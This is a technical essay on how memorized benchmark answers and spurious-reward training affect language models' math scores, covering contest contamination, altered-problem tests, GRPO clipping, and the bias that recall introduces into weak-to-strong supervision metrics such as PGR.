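A comparison that doesn't correct for difficulty is much harder to interpret. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with a training cutoff of July 2024 scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and whenever it finished on a new problem, its answer was right. The paper therefore concludes that the score fell because the new problems were harder or less familiar, not because the model could no longer rely on recall. But remembering a solution could also help a model finish its reasoning, so the lower rate on new problems is compatible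 with both explanations.

The unfinished attempts in the same paper do show a trace of memorization. The model gave the right answer in 6.6% of them on the old problems and in none on the new ones. However, AIME 2025 had only 19 unfinished attempts, and if the rate were still 6.6%, the chance of no correct answers among them would be about 27%.

New contest problems may also have older versions online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet for the 2025 problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. For example, the first AIME problem is close to a Quora question about which bases $b$ make $9b + 7$ divisible by $b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, $b + 7$ must divide 56, and a model that has seen this trick has little left to do. If a similar problem has different numbers, a model can learn the method from it but not the answer.

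Balunovic and colleagues say that most of these were easier problems and that they don't affect the overall results. That is true for strong models but less clear for weak ones, as some of MathArena's scores show:

| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | before both contests | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | before both contests | 33.3% | 18.3% |
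| DeepSeek-R1 | before both contests | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | before both contests | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 (high) | after both contests | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Top 1% of human participants | | 84.4% | 66.8% |

The smallest model's 20% on the AIME amounts to 6 problems, all of which could be among the 8 with versions online. The score of o3-mini amounts to 26 problems, which must include at least 18 of the other 22. OpenAI released it in January 2025, before either contest, so it must have been very good at problems of this kind. GPT-5's higher scores are harder to interpret because they could come from more skill, exposure to the 2025 problems, or both.

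By 2026 the strongest models were scoring close to 100% on such contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. OpenAI published that model's system card in April, two months after the contests, so the model could have seen the problems in training. Even a perfect score on earlier years' contests would also be only 3 points higher, so any drop would be small. The paper now recommends these contests mainly for testing smaller models and new methods, which is how most oversight experiments would use them.

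Better evidence of skill in recent models comes from contests that require full proofs. The MathArena researchers gave the December 2025 Putnam exam, an American undergraduate contest, to models available at the time and sent the solutions to the official graders. One DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. A memorized final answer does not help with a problem that asks for a proof, so recall is unlikely to explain this result.

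### Altered problems

A cheaper way to get new problems is to change old ones. Take the problem about Jayden, who will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years. If Ernesto is now $n$ and the number of years is $k$, then Jayden's age is

$$\frac{n + k}{2} - k = \frac{n - k}{2}.$$

With $n = 11$ and $k = 3$, this gives the original answer, 4. A program can choose other values, such as $n = 17$ and $k = 5$, which give 6. It has to avoid values that produce a fractional age, such as $n = 12$ and $k = 3$, which would make Jayden 4.5 years old.

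The functional version of MATH, introduced by Srivastava and colleagues in 2024, applies this idea to competition problems. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each problem becomes a small program that generates a new version with slightly different numbers for every test. Models did worse on the new versions, which suggested substantial contamination of MATH even in frontier models. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, similarly turns GSM8K problems into templates. MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues, makes deeper changes to hard MATH problems. In its hard version, a small edit makes the original method fail, so a model that applies the remembered method will get the wrong answer.

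A model that succeeds when only the numbers change may still have learned the method from a solution it has seen. Balunovic and colleagues raise this objection to altered problems in general, because such problems keep the original's reasoning pattern, while a new contest problem can require a new idea. MATH-Perturb's hard problems partly address this objection, but they are more difficult than the originals, so even a model that had never seen MATH would show some of the drop in scores. Randomly generated arithmetic problems avoid exposure to particular test items but test only a narrow skill.

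The SDAR-Chat models give some idea of how much difficulty can contribute. One of them scored 85.90% on GSM8K, 79.25% on GSM1k and 73.87% on GSMPlus, the edited version of GSM8K. Recall can't help on GSM1k if the set was really fresh for the model, while on GSMPlus it might still help a little. If lost recall were the whole explanation, the model should therefore have done at least as well on GSMPlus as on GSM1k. It did about 5 points worse, and the likely reason is that the edited problems are harder. (Stored answers could also do active harm, if the model recognizes a problem and gives the old answer despite the edit. This would make the drop on altered problems larger than the original gain from exposure.)

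Changing the context of a problem can lower scores even when the problem itself stays the same. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write plausible but misleading hints and added them to math problems, which lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. Because the problems and answers had not changed, these losses are weak evidence about memorization. They show that models are easily distracted, and an alteration that makes a problem longer or stranger could lower scores for the same reason.

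Another kind of alteration is meant to hold difficulty constant. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the wording and numbers of GSM8K problems but redefines the arithmetic operators, so that the solutions are new. It then tests for contamination by measuring whether a model predicts a problem better or worse after seeing other examples from the same set. Such examples usually help with unfamiliar text, so the test treats a worse prediction as a sign of exposure. Across four small models, the test flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the original GSM8K problems and none of the altered ones. The paper concludes that memorized text is the only remaining explanation.

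That conclusion goes further than the result allows. When a problem redefines operators, a few examples show the model how the new rules work, so they would help on every altered problem, whether or not the model had memorized the original. The high figures for GSM8K are still a warning sign, but the zero for the altered problems doesn't confirm it.

### Two readings of a zero drop

When a model does equally well on old and new problems, the simplest explanation is that it never memorized the old ones, but it may also have memorized some of them and be strong enough to solve both sets anyway. Zhang and colleagues leaned toward the second explanation for the frontier models of 2024, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for its largest model alone.

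A simple model shows why a zero drop says little about recall in a strong system. Suppose that a model can solve a share $s$ of problems by skill and recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the old test, and that the two are independent. Its score on fresh problems is $s$. On the old test it gets the recalled problems right and solves a share $s$ of the rest, so

$$\text{drop} = \bigl[r + (1 - r)s\bigr] - s = r(1 - s).$$

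Phi-2's drop of 6 points, with $s$ a little over 0.5, would correspond to recalling about one problem in eight. A model with $s = 0.95$ that recalled 30% of GSM8K would drop by only 1.5 points, and one that had memorized all of it would drop by only 5. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.7 points between two scores near 95% on sets the size of GSM8K and GSM1k, and GSM1k may also be slightly easier. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a strong model that recalls nothing from one that recalls nearly a third of the answers. Recall is also unlikely to be independent of skill. If the most widely copied problems are easy ones that the model could solve anyway, the drop is even smaller.

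An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods for suppressing memorized answers, which researchers usually judge by whether a contaminated model's average score returns to that of a clean one. If the contaminated model's chance of success is too high on half of the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the averages match even though the models differ on every question. Hou and colleagues therefore compare the two models question by question. A fresh set of problems doesn't allow this comparison because its questions differ from the old ones. A gain from recall on some old problems could be offset by other old problems that happen to be harder than their new counterparts.

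The murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that a model could also show no drop in score without having either stored test answers or broad skill. Training a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K could raise its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k equally, because Zhang and colleagues made the new set so similar to the original. The model might still do badly on grade-school problems in another style. Such training would help less on new contests, because their problems vary more.

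*The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a possible case of a strong model recalling particular answers. Anthropic's Sonnet, at its low-effort setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly using about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the same-numbered problems in AIME 2026. The paper treats this gap as a sign of retrieval but not proof, since the 2026 problems are different and may have needed more work.

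## Why did meaningless rewards improve Qwen's math scores?

Testing on fresh problems measures how much exposure inflates a score, but not what a training method brings out in a model. The best evidence on the latter comes from a dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Yuan and colleagues used as their strong student. When researchers trained it with spurious rewards, which carry no correct information about the answer, its math scores rose almost as much as with correct rewards.

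### The result and its first explanation

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning Kocyigit and Yildirim used, and also had it attempt each problem 16 times. The training problems were separate from the test problems, and the researchers varied only the rule for awarding points. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

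| What earned a point | Gain (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The coin flip is the hardest of these rewards to explain. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if most of the attempts that the coin flip rewards are correct, most of the ones it penalizes are too. Rewarding mostly correct attempts therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

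Other model families did not respond this way. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved with informative rewards but generally not with spurious ones. OLMo2-7B gained much only from correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out useful habits the model had learned in pretraining. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, against 28.0% of the others. (One table gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. The researchers also raised the score to 64.4% without training, by making every answer begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python. The same sentence cut the Llama model's score to 15.2%.

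The code habit matters, but it doesn't rule out recall. One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is $\sqrt{117} = 3\sqrt{13}$. The model wrote a short program and gave its output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. A model of this size is unlikely to have calculated that, so it had probably memorized the number. But it could have seen the number on any page that mentions $\sqrt{117}$, not necessarily in a copy of the test problem.

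There is also evidence of mathematical skill. Shao and colleagues report that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which stored answers can't explain. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code, so that habit depended on familiar wording. But code can't be the whole explanation either, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when they rewarded the wrong answers only if they came without Python.

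The model's AIME scores suggest that exposure to the problems played a part. Coin-flip rewards raised its score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, which was public before the model's release. On the 2025 exam, which came out afterward, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. However, this difference is only about two problems.

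### Half of MATH-500 from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the gains came mainly from contamination. They used a partial-prompt test, which gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest or give the answer. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

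The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results when it always picked the most probable next token.

| Test set | Rest reproduced exactly from first 60% | Correct answer from first 60% | Correct answer from whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

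When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for only 3.8% of them. Completing a problem's text requires no mathematical ability, so the difference between Llama and Qwen is strong evidence that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data. Newer Qwen models show the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, reproduced 43.6%.

The figures for correct answers are harder to interpret. Qwen gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems and Llama3.1-8B to 2.4%, but in this setup Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the problems even when it saw the full text. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, because it solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones.

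A model can also reproduce a question from memory and then work out the answer. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems it restored, which is its usual rate, it would have answered about 39% of the truncated problems correctly. It did better than that, but this may be because it restored some problems in slightly different words, or because the ones it restored were easier than average.

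The AIME results are better evidence that the model had stored answers as well as questions. Given the first 40% of each 2024 problem, it reproduced the rest of 5 problems and gave 4 correct answers. It probably solved about 4 of those 5, since it could hardly have answered a problem without completing the text. Given the 2025 problems in full, it solved only 6.9% of them on average over 16 attempts. Five problems is a very small sample, but a model that solves so few new AIME problems is unlikely to have solved four old ones by skill alone.

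### How much of the gain was only a better prompt?

A chat template is the fixed text that a chat model expects around a user's question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model without chat training, so this format is unfamiliar to it. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, close to the score with the template, and reached 70.8% after 300 steps of training with the coin-flip reward. The training therefore achieved no more than leaving out the template would have.

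An irrelevant prompt can produce most of the same gain without any training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that one such prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, to 72.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, it should at least beat prompting. By that standard, the coin-flip reward added nothing, and the wrong-answer reward's 73.5% is too close to the prompt's score to rule out chance on a 500-problem test. Training with correct rewards still beat the prompt by about 6 points.

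An unfamiliar format can hide a model's math skill as easily as its memorized answers, so the return to 72.2% isn't necessarily a sign of recall, though Wu and colleagues treat it as one. Their partial-prompt results are better evidence that the 72.2% score includes a lot of recall.

The same comparison weakens the case for a latent skill in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. After training on the weak supervisor's solutions, their student scored 71.2%, no better than the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues got from the untrained model. The two teams evaluated the model differently, so these scores aren't directly comparable. But the supervisor may have taught the student little more than a format for giving answers it already had.

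### How a coin flip can strengthen probable tokens

The prompt results show that the model could already score much higher, but not why random feedback would move it in that direction. Shao and colleagues traced this to a rule in GRPO called clipping. The algorithm compares the probability that the model now gives each token with the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. Call the ratio of new to old $\rho$. Each attempt also has an advantage $A$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For each token, training tries to increase

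$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\bigr),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Under a coin flip, this works as follows:

1. Without clipping, a positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The coin flip has nothing to do with the attempt, so the pushes cancel out on average.
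2. With clipping, a positive advantage stops pushing once the probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value. A negative advantage stops pushing once the probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value.
3. The opposite pushes continue. A token that has risen past the upper limit therefore gets only downward pushes, and a token that has fallen past the lower limit gets only upward ones.

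The average push is then

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number and $\nabla\rho$ is the direction of change that makes the token more probable.

A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never gets the downward push. If its probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, it gets pushed back up. Random changes can therefore raise its probability without correction, while large falls get corrected. The same is true of any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can pass either, so the corrections work in both directions and its probability should show no particular trend.

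Wu and colleagues use these two cases to explain why the coin flip helped on MATH-500. They checked the numbers in the model's answers to 100 MATH-500 problems and found that the model had given them high probabilities even before training. They attribute this to memorization. But a number can also be highly probable because the earlier steps determine it. A model that had never seen the problem about Jayden's age would still be nearly certain to write 14 after "11 + 3 =". Clipping strengthens whatever is already probable, whether a memorized answer, a habit of writing code or a correct calculation.

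Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice problem involving no language or reasoning, where GRPO came to favor the options it was initially more likely to choose. In their language model experiments, GRPO with random rewards could raise or lower math performance considerably, while two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left it unchanged. The bias therefore doesn't depend on memorized answers, though the size of the gain on MATH-500 might depend on them.

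### Is clipping really the cause?

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, coin-flip rewards no longer reliably improved scores, though individual runs varied so much that some improved by chance. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

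They calculate that the clipping correction was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. A correction that small could still matter, because small pushes in a consistent direction can add up, while the rest of the signal averages to zero when rewards are assigned by coin flip. The gains in training without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the correction's small size.

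Chen and colleagues also found a gain outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before the training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test questions, did not make similar gains. The researchers conclude that contamination doesn't account for the improvements.

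The small Qwen model's failure suggests that exposure alone isn't enough. But the Llama result can't show that exposure is unnecessary because, as Chen and colleagues note, both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. A similar gain on fresh problems would have been much better evidence.

Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If $n$ of $G$ attempts are correct, they calculate the average loss of credit to the correct attempts as

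$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

When a coin flip replaces accurate rewards, the correct attempts in a group of 16 lose an average total credit of 4 if half the attempts are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. That is all the credit accurate rewards would have given them, so on average the coin flip gives them none. The smaller loss at higher accuracy may help explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less during training, but it doesn't explain why they rise.

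A simpler possibility is that the training makes a model repeat its most common behavior more consistently, which helps if that behavior is usually right. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this, finding that training with random rewards makes the outputs of many model families less varied. *Mirage or Method?* similarly links the strange results to how often a model can already solve the task within several attempts. But a model that has memorized a test will also do well by that measure, so this explanation overlaps with contamination.

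### RandomCalculation, a test with nothing to remember

To remove exposure altogether, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random. RandomCalculation has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One of the 5-step problems is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365.$$

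The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on the other 300. A model would almost never match every decimal, so they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above would earn almost the full point, and an answer of 8000 would still earn about 0.47.

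With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or wrong rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. When the researchers reversed the reward, performance collapsed. They conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH-500, since it should have produced gains on these problems too.

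That conclusion is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than exposure. It tests long arithmetic with awkward decimals instead of competition math, and the training problems and the reward were different too. Wu and colleagues' account of clipping gives another reason to expect no gain. They put the typical probability of an answer token at about 0.5 on the 10-step problems, as one would expect on any new problem that the model finds hard. The probabilities would be higher on new problems that it finds easy, and a random reward might well help there. A fairer test would use new competition problems that are about as easy for the model as MATH-500.

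Wu and colleagues also compared the wording of the model's answers before and after training. The wording overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, and on MATH-500 it overlapped more after random rewards than after correct ones. They interpreted both results as signs that the model was retrieving memorized answers. But random rewards also left the wording closer to the original on RandomCalculation, where the model had nothing to retrieve, so the greater overlap after random rewards is not evidence of memorization.

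### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training with wrong answers went on, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. In the Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The Qwen model therefore got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them, as one would expect if training had strengthened a direct link from question to answer.

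Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal activations into the untrained model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The gains remained high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They believe that the model retrieves the stored answer in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to it. They found no comparable pattern in Llama. They also report that they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by scaling the activity of particular neurons in these layers.

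The study's main weakness is how it selected problems. It counted a MATH-500 problem as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after training. A problem that the model solved with a newly elicited skill would also be counted, so the layers the study identified could be partly involved in ordinary problem solving. The falling perplexity and the contrast with Llama make recall more likely, but neither shows how much of the gain comes from recall.

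Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, which they used as a leak-free test set. The model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model a better format or brought out latent ability. Spurious rewards can apparently bring out a little skill as well as memorized answers.

### Is recall easier to draw out than skill?

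Random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen, but small or unreliable gains on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and RandomCalculation. Correct rewards did clearly better than random ones on AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation, so rewards that carry information about the answers seem to matter more when the model hasn't memorized them.

However, the sets the model had seen were mostly easier for it, and none of these experiments varied exposure while keeping difficulty the same. The same pattern would appear if the model needed less help with familiar kinds of problems, whether or not it had memorized them. Kocyigit and Yildirim controlled exposure, but they trained with correct rewards. Most of the gain from coin-flip rewards also disappears once the untrained model gets a better prompt. Recall probably accounts for much of the high MATH-500 score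 that remains, since the model could reproduce so many of the problems, but nobody has measured how much.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues now write that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. They also recommend using such rewards as a control in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. This matters for oversight experiments even if the dispute over recall remains unsettled. Feedback with no information in it raised this student's MATH-500 score by 21 points, so a gain of 11 points under a weak supervisor is not evidence that the student learned any mathematics from the supervisor's labels.

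## How do memorized answers change the measured success of weak supervision?

Memorized answers can raise any of the three scores used to calculate PGR: the weak supervisor's, the student's and the strong ceiling's. They can therefore raise PGR, lower it or leave it unchanged. A simple model with made-up numbers shows when each happens.

### How recall raises PGR

Suppose the strong model has memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the test problems and gives them correctly after any kind of training. On the other problems it needs skill, and there the student scores $s$ and the strong ceiling scores $c$. The weak supervisor has memorized nothing and scores $w$ on the whole test. The true PGR, which the researchers would get if nobody had memorized anything, is $(s-w)/(c-w)$. What they measure is

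$$\text{measured PGR} = \frac{m + (1-m)s - w}{m + (1-m)c - w}.$$

Take $w = 0.40$, $s = 0.50$ and $c = 0.70$. The true PGR is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. If the strong model has memorized 30% of the answers, the student's score rises to 0.65 and the ceiling to 0.79, so the measured PGR is 0.25 / 0.39, or 0.64. A student that learned nothing beyond its supervisor's level ($s = 0.40$) would still get a PGR of 0.46. Even a student that is worse than its supervisor on new problems can appear to have closed part of the gap:

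| Student's score on new problems | True PGR | Measured, $m = 0.1$ | Measured, $m = 0.3$ | Measured, $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.33 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The student and the ceiling both get every memorized problem right, so on those problems alone the PGR is 1. The measured PGR is a weighted average of that 1 and the true value:

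$$\text{measured PGR} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{s-w}{c-w}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{m(1-w)}{m(1-w) + (1-m)(c-w)}.$$

Recall averages PGR with 1, so it raises PGR whenever the student's score $s$ is below the ceiling $c$. If the student beats the ceiling, as in some of Shi and colleagues' results, recall lowers PGR toward 1.

The weight $\lambda$ is the share of the measured gap that comes from memorized problems, and it can be much larger than $m$. In the example, 30% of the problems account for 46% of the gap. The difference between $\lambda$ and $m$ is greater when the gap is small. Shi and colleagues' GSM8K figures for Llama 3 imply a supervisor at about 74.8% and a ceiling at about 80.4%. If the strong model had memorized a tenth of the answers and the supervisor none, recall would account for 2.5 points of that gap, or nearly half. But plain training on the supervisor's labels gave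 a PGR of only 7%, which is some evidence against recall on that scale. With that much recall, the PGR would be this low only if the student did much worse than its supervisor on the other problems or if training failed to elicit the memorized answers.

Memorized answers can also make a failed experiment look valid. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor outscores the ceiling, since there is then no gap to recover. Suppose that on new problems the supervisor scores 0.40, the ceiling 0.38 and the student 0.35. If 30% of the answers are memorized and the supervisor's score stays the same, the ceiling rises to 0.57 and the student to 0.55, giving a measured PGR of 0.87.

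### When the supervisor or the ceiling recalls more

A supervisor that recalls nothing is an extreme case. Burns and colleagues used models with the same pretraining data, so the supervisor had been exposed to the same test problems as the student and could recall fewer of them only because it was smaller. Wen and colleagues took precautions against memorization, but their supervisor came from an older generation of Qwen models than the student. The student's data could therefore include problems that came out too late to be in the supervisor's data, and one of their math tests uses AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

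If all three models recall the same problems, PGR doesn't change. In the example, the scores become 0.58, 0.65 and 0.79, and the PGR is 0.07 / 0.21, or 0.33 as before. But the gaps shrink by 30%, which makes the estimate noisier. Problems that every model gets right from memory don't help distinguish the models, so a 500-problem test is only as precise as a 350-problem one. If the supervisor recalls half as many answers as the strong model, the measured PGR rises to 0.53. The bias therefore depends on how many more answers the strong model recalls than its supervisor does.

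This gives a rough estimate of how much recall would explain Yuan and colleagues' PGR of 0.58 in the Qwen experiment. For the true PGR to be zero, the student would have to recall about 30% of MATH-500 if the supervisor recalled nothing, or about 46% if the supervisor recalled half as many answers as the student. Neither figure is absurd given the student's results on the partial-prompt test, but the supervisor came from the same model family, so it may have recalled answers too, and nobody knows how many.

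PGR falls if the model gives memorized answers only after training on correct labels. The ceiling then rises to 0.79 while the student stays at 0.50, so the measured PGR is 0.10 / 0.39, or 0.26. This would understate how well a working method performs.

Kocyigit and Yildirim planted the GSM8K test problems in the same prompt format they later used for evaluation, and their SFT used nearly the same format with GSM8K's own correct solutions. This training might bring back stored answers more easily than imitating a weak model's differently written solutions, but that is a guess because they didn't train on weak labels. Qwen's high scores after training with random rewards also suggest that correct labels are not always necessary.

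The opposite mismatch increases the upward bias. If the student gives all of its memorized answers but the ceiling gives only half, the measured PGR in the example is 0.72. Yuan and colleagues' comparison might have this problem, since they trained the student by imitation and the ceiling with GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that SFT gave contaminated models a larger advantage on GSM8K than GRPO did in three of their four models. But the difference was at most about 2 points, and adding 2 points to Yuan and colleagues' ceiling would lower the PGR only from 0.58 to 0.53.

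A simple precaution is to put the ceiling through the same steps as the student. Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra round of training on text from the task, without the labels. This also helped models trained on correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling too, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Their reason had nothing to do with recall, but the precaution also makes it less likely that one model gives more of its memorized answers than the other.

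### Does recall cancel out when researchers compare two methods?

Researchers who only want to know which of two methods is better may not need the true PGR. If both methods train the same strong model, memorized answers could raise both scores without changing which method ranks higher.

Memorized answers don't change which of two methods scores higher if both methods bring out the same share of them. Suppose method A scores 0.55 on new problems and method B scores 0.50. If 30% of the answers are memorized and both methods bring out all of them, the scores become 0.685 and 0.65. A still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Its relative advantage in PGR shrinks too. A's true PGR is 0.50 and B's is 0.33, so A recovers 50% more of the performance gap than B, but the measured values are 0.73 and 0.64, a difference of only 14%.

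The ranking can reverse if the methods bring out different shares. Suppose A brings out half of the memorized answers and has to rely on skill for the rest, while B brings out all of them. Then

$$\text{A: } 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.55 \approx 0.62, \qquad \text{B: } 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65.$$

The worse method now scores higher. Method A would need to bring out about three-quarters of the memorized answers to keep its lead. If it brings out only half, it falls behind once the model has memorized more than about 18% of the test.

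The best evidence that contamination cancels out comes from comparisons between models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalyzed the answers of 47 public models on four benchmarks, including 659 GSM8K problems. They ranked the models on the original problems and again on reworded versions. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs met the study's standard for a model gaining more than its peers from the original wording, which also required a higher score on the original problems than on newly generated ones. The largest case was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

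The method can detect unequal contamination when it is large. When Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test set, one fell 17 places on the reworded problems and another fell 10. But this check did not detect a model trained on reworded test problems, and only the comparison with newly generated problems did. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that the method cannot detect contamination that is equal across all models.

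In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng found that contamination had to favor some models by about 16 points before it noticeably disturbed the overall ranking. This result is less reassuring for oversight methods, whose scores are often much closer together than those of 47 models of different sizes and generations. In the example with methods A and B, recall favors B by only about 8 points, enough to reverse A's 5-point lead.

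The size of the lead therefore matters a lot. Yang and colleagues compared three variants of their training on GSM8K. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the scores ranged from 45.03% to 60.12%, and only a big difference in recall would produce a gap like that. With Mistral-7b as the supervisor, they ranged only from 66.64% to 68.39%. Kocyigit and Yildirim's small differences between SFT and GRPO would be enough to reorder the three variants there.

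Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning may be especially unreliable. Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more, because prompting should work well on tasks that the model already expects to see. They did not test this. If they are right, a prompt that beats fine-tuning on a public benchmark could still lose to it on new problems.

Recall doesn't cancel out either when researchers apply one method to strong models of different sizes. If a small student has memorized 10% of the answers and a large one 30%, and both have a true PGR of 0.33, researchers would measure 0.45 for the small student and 0.64 for the large one. They might conclude that weak supervision works better on larger models, even though only the amount of recall differs.

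### Relaxing the assumptions

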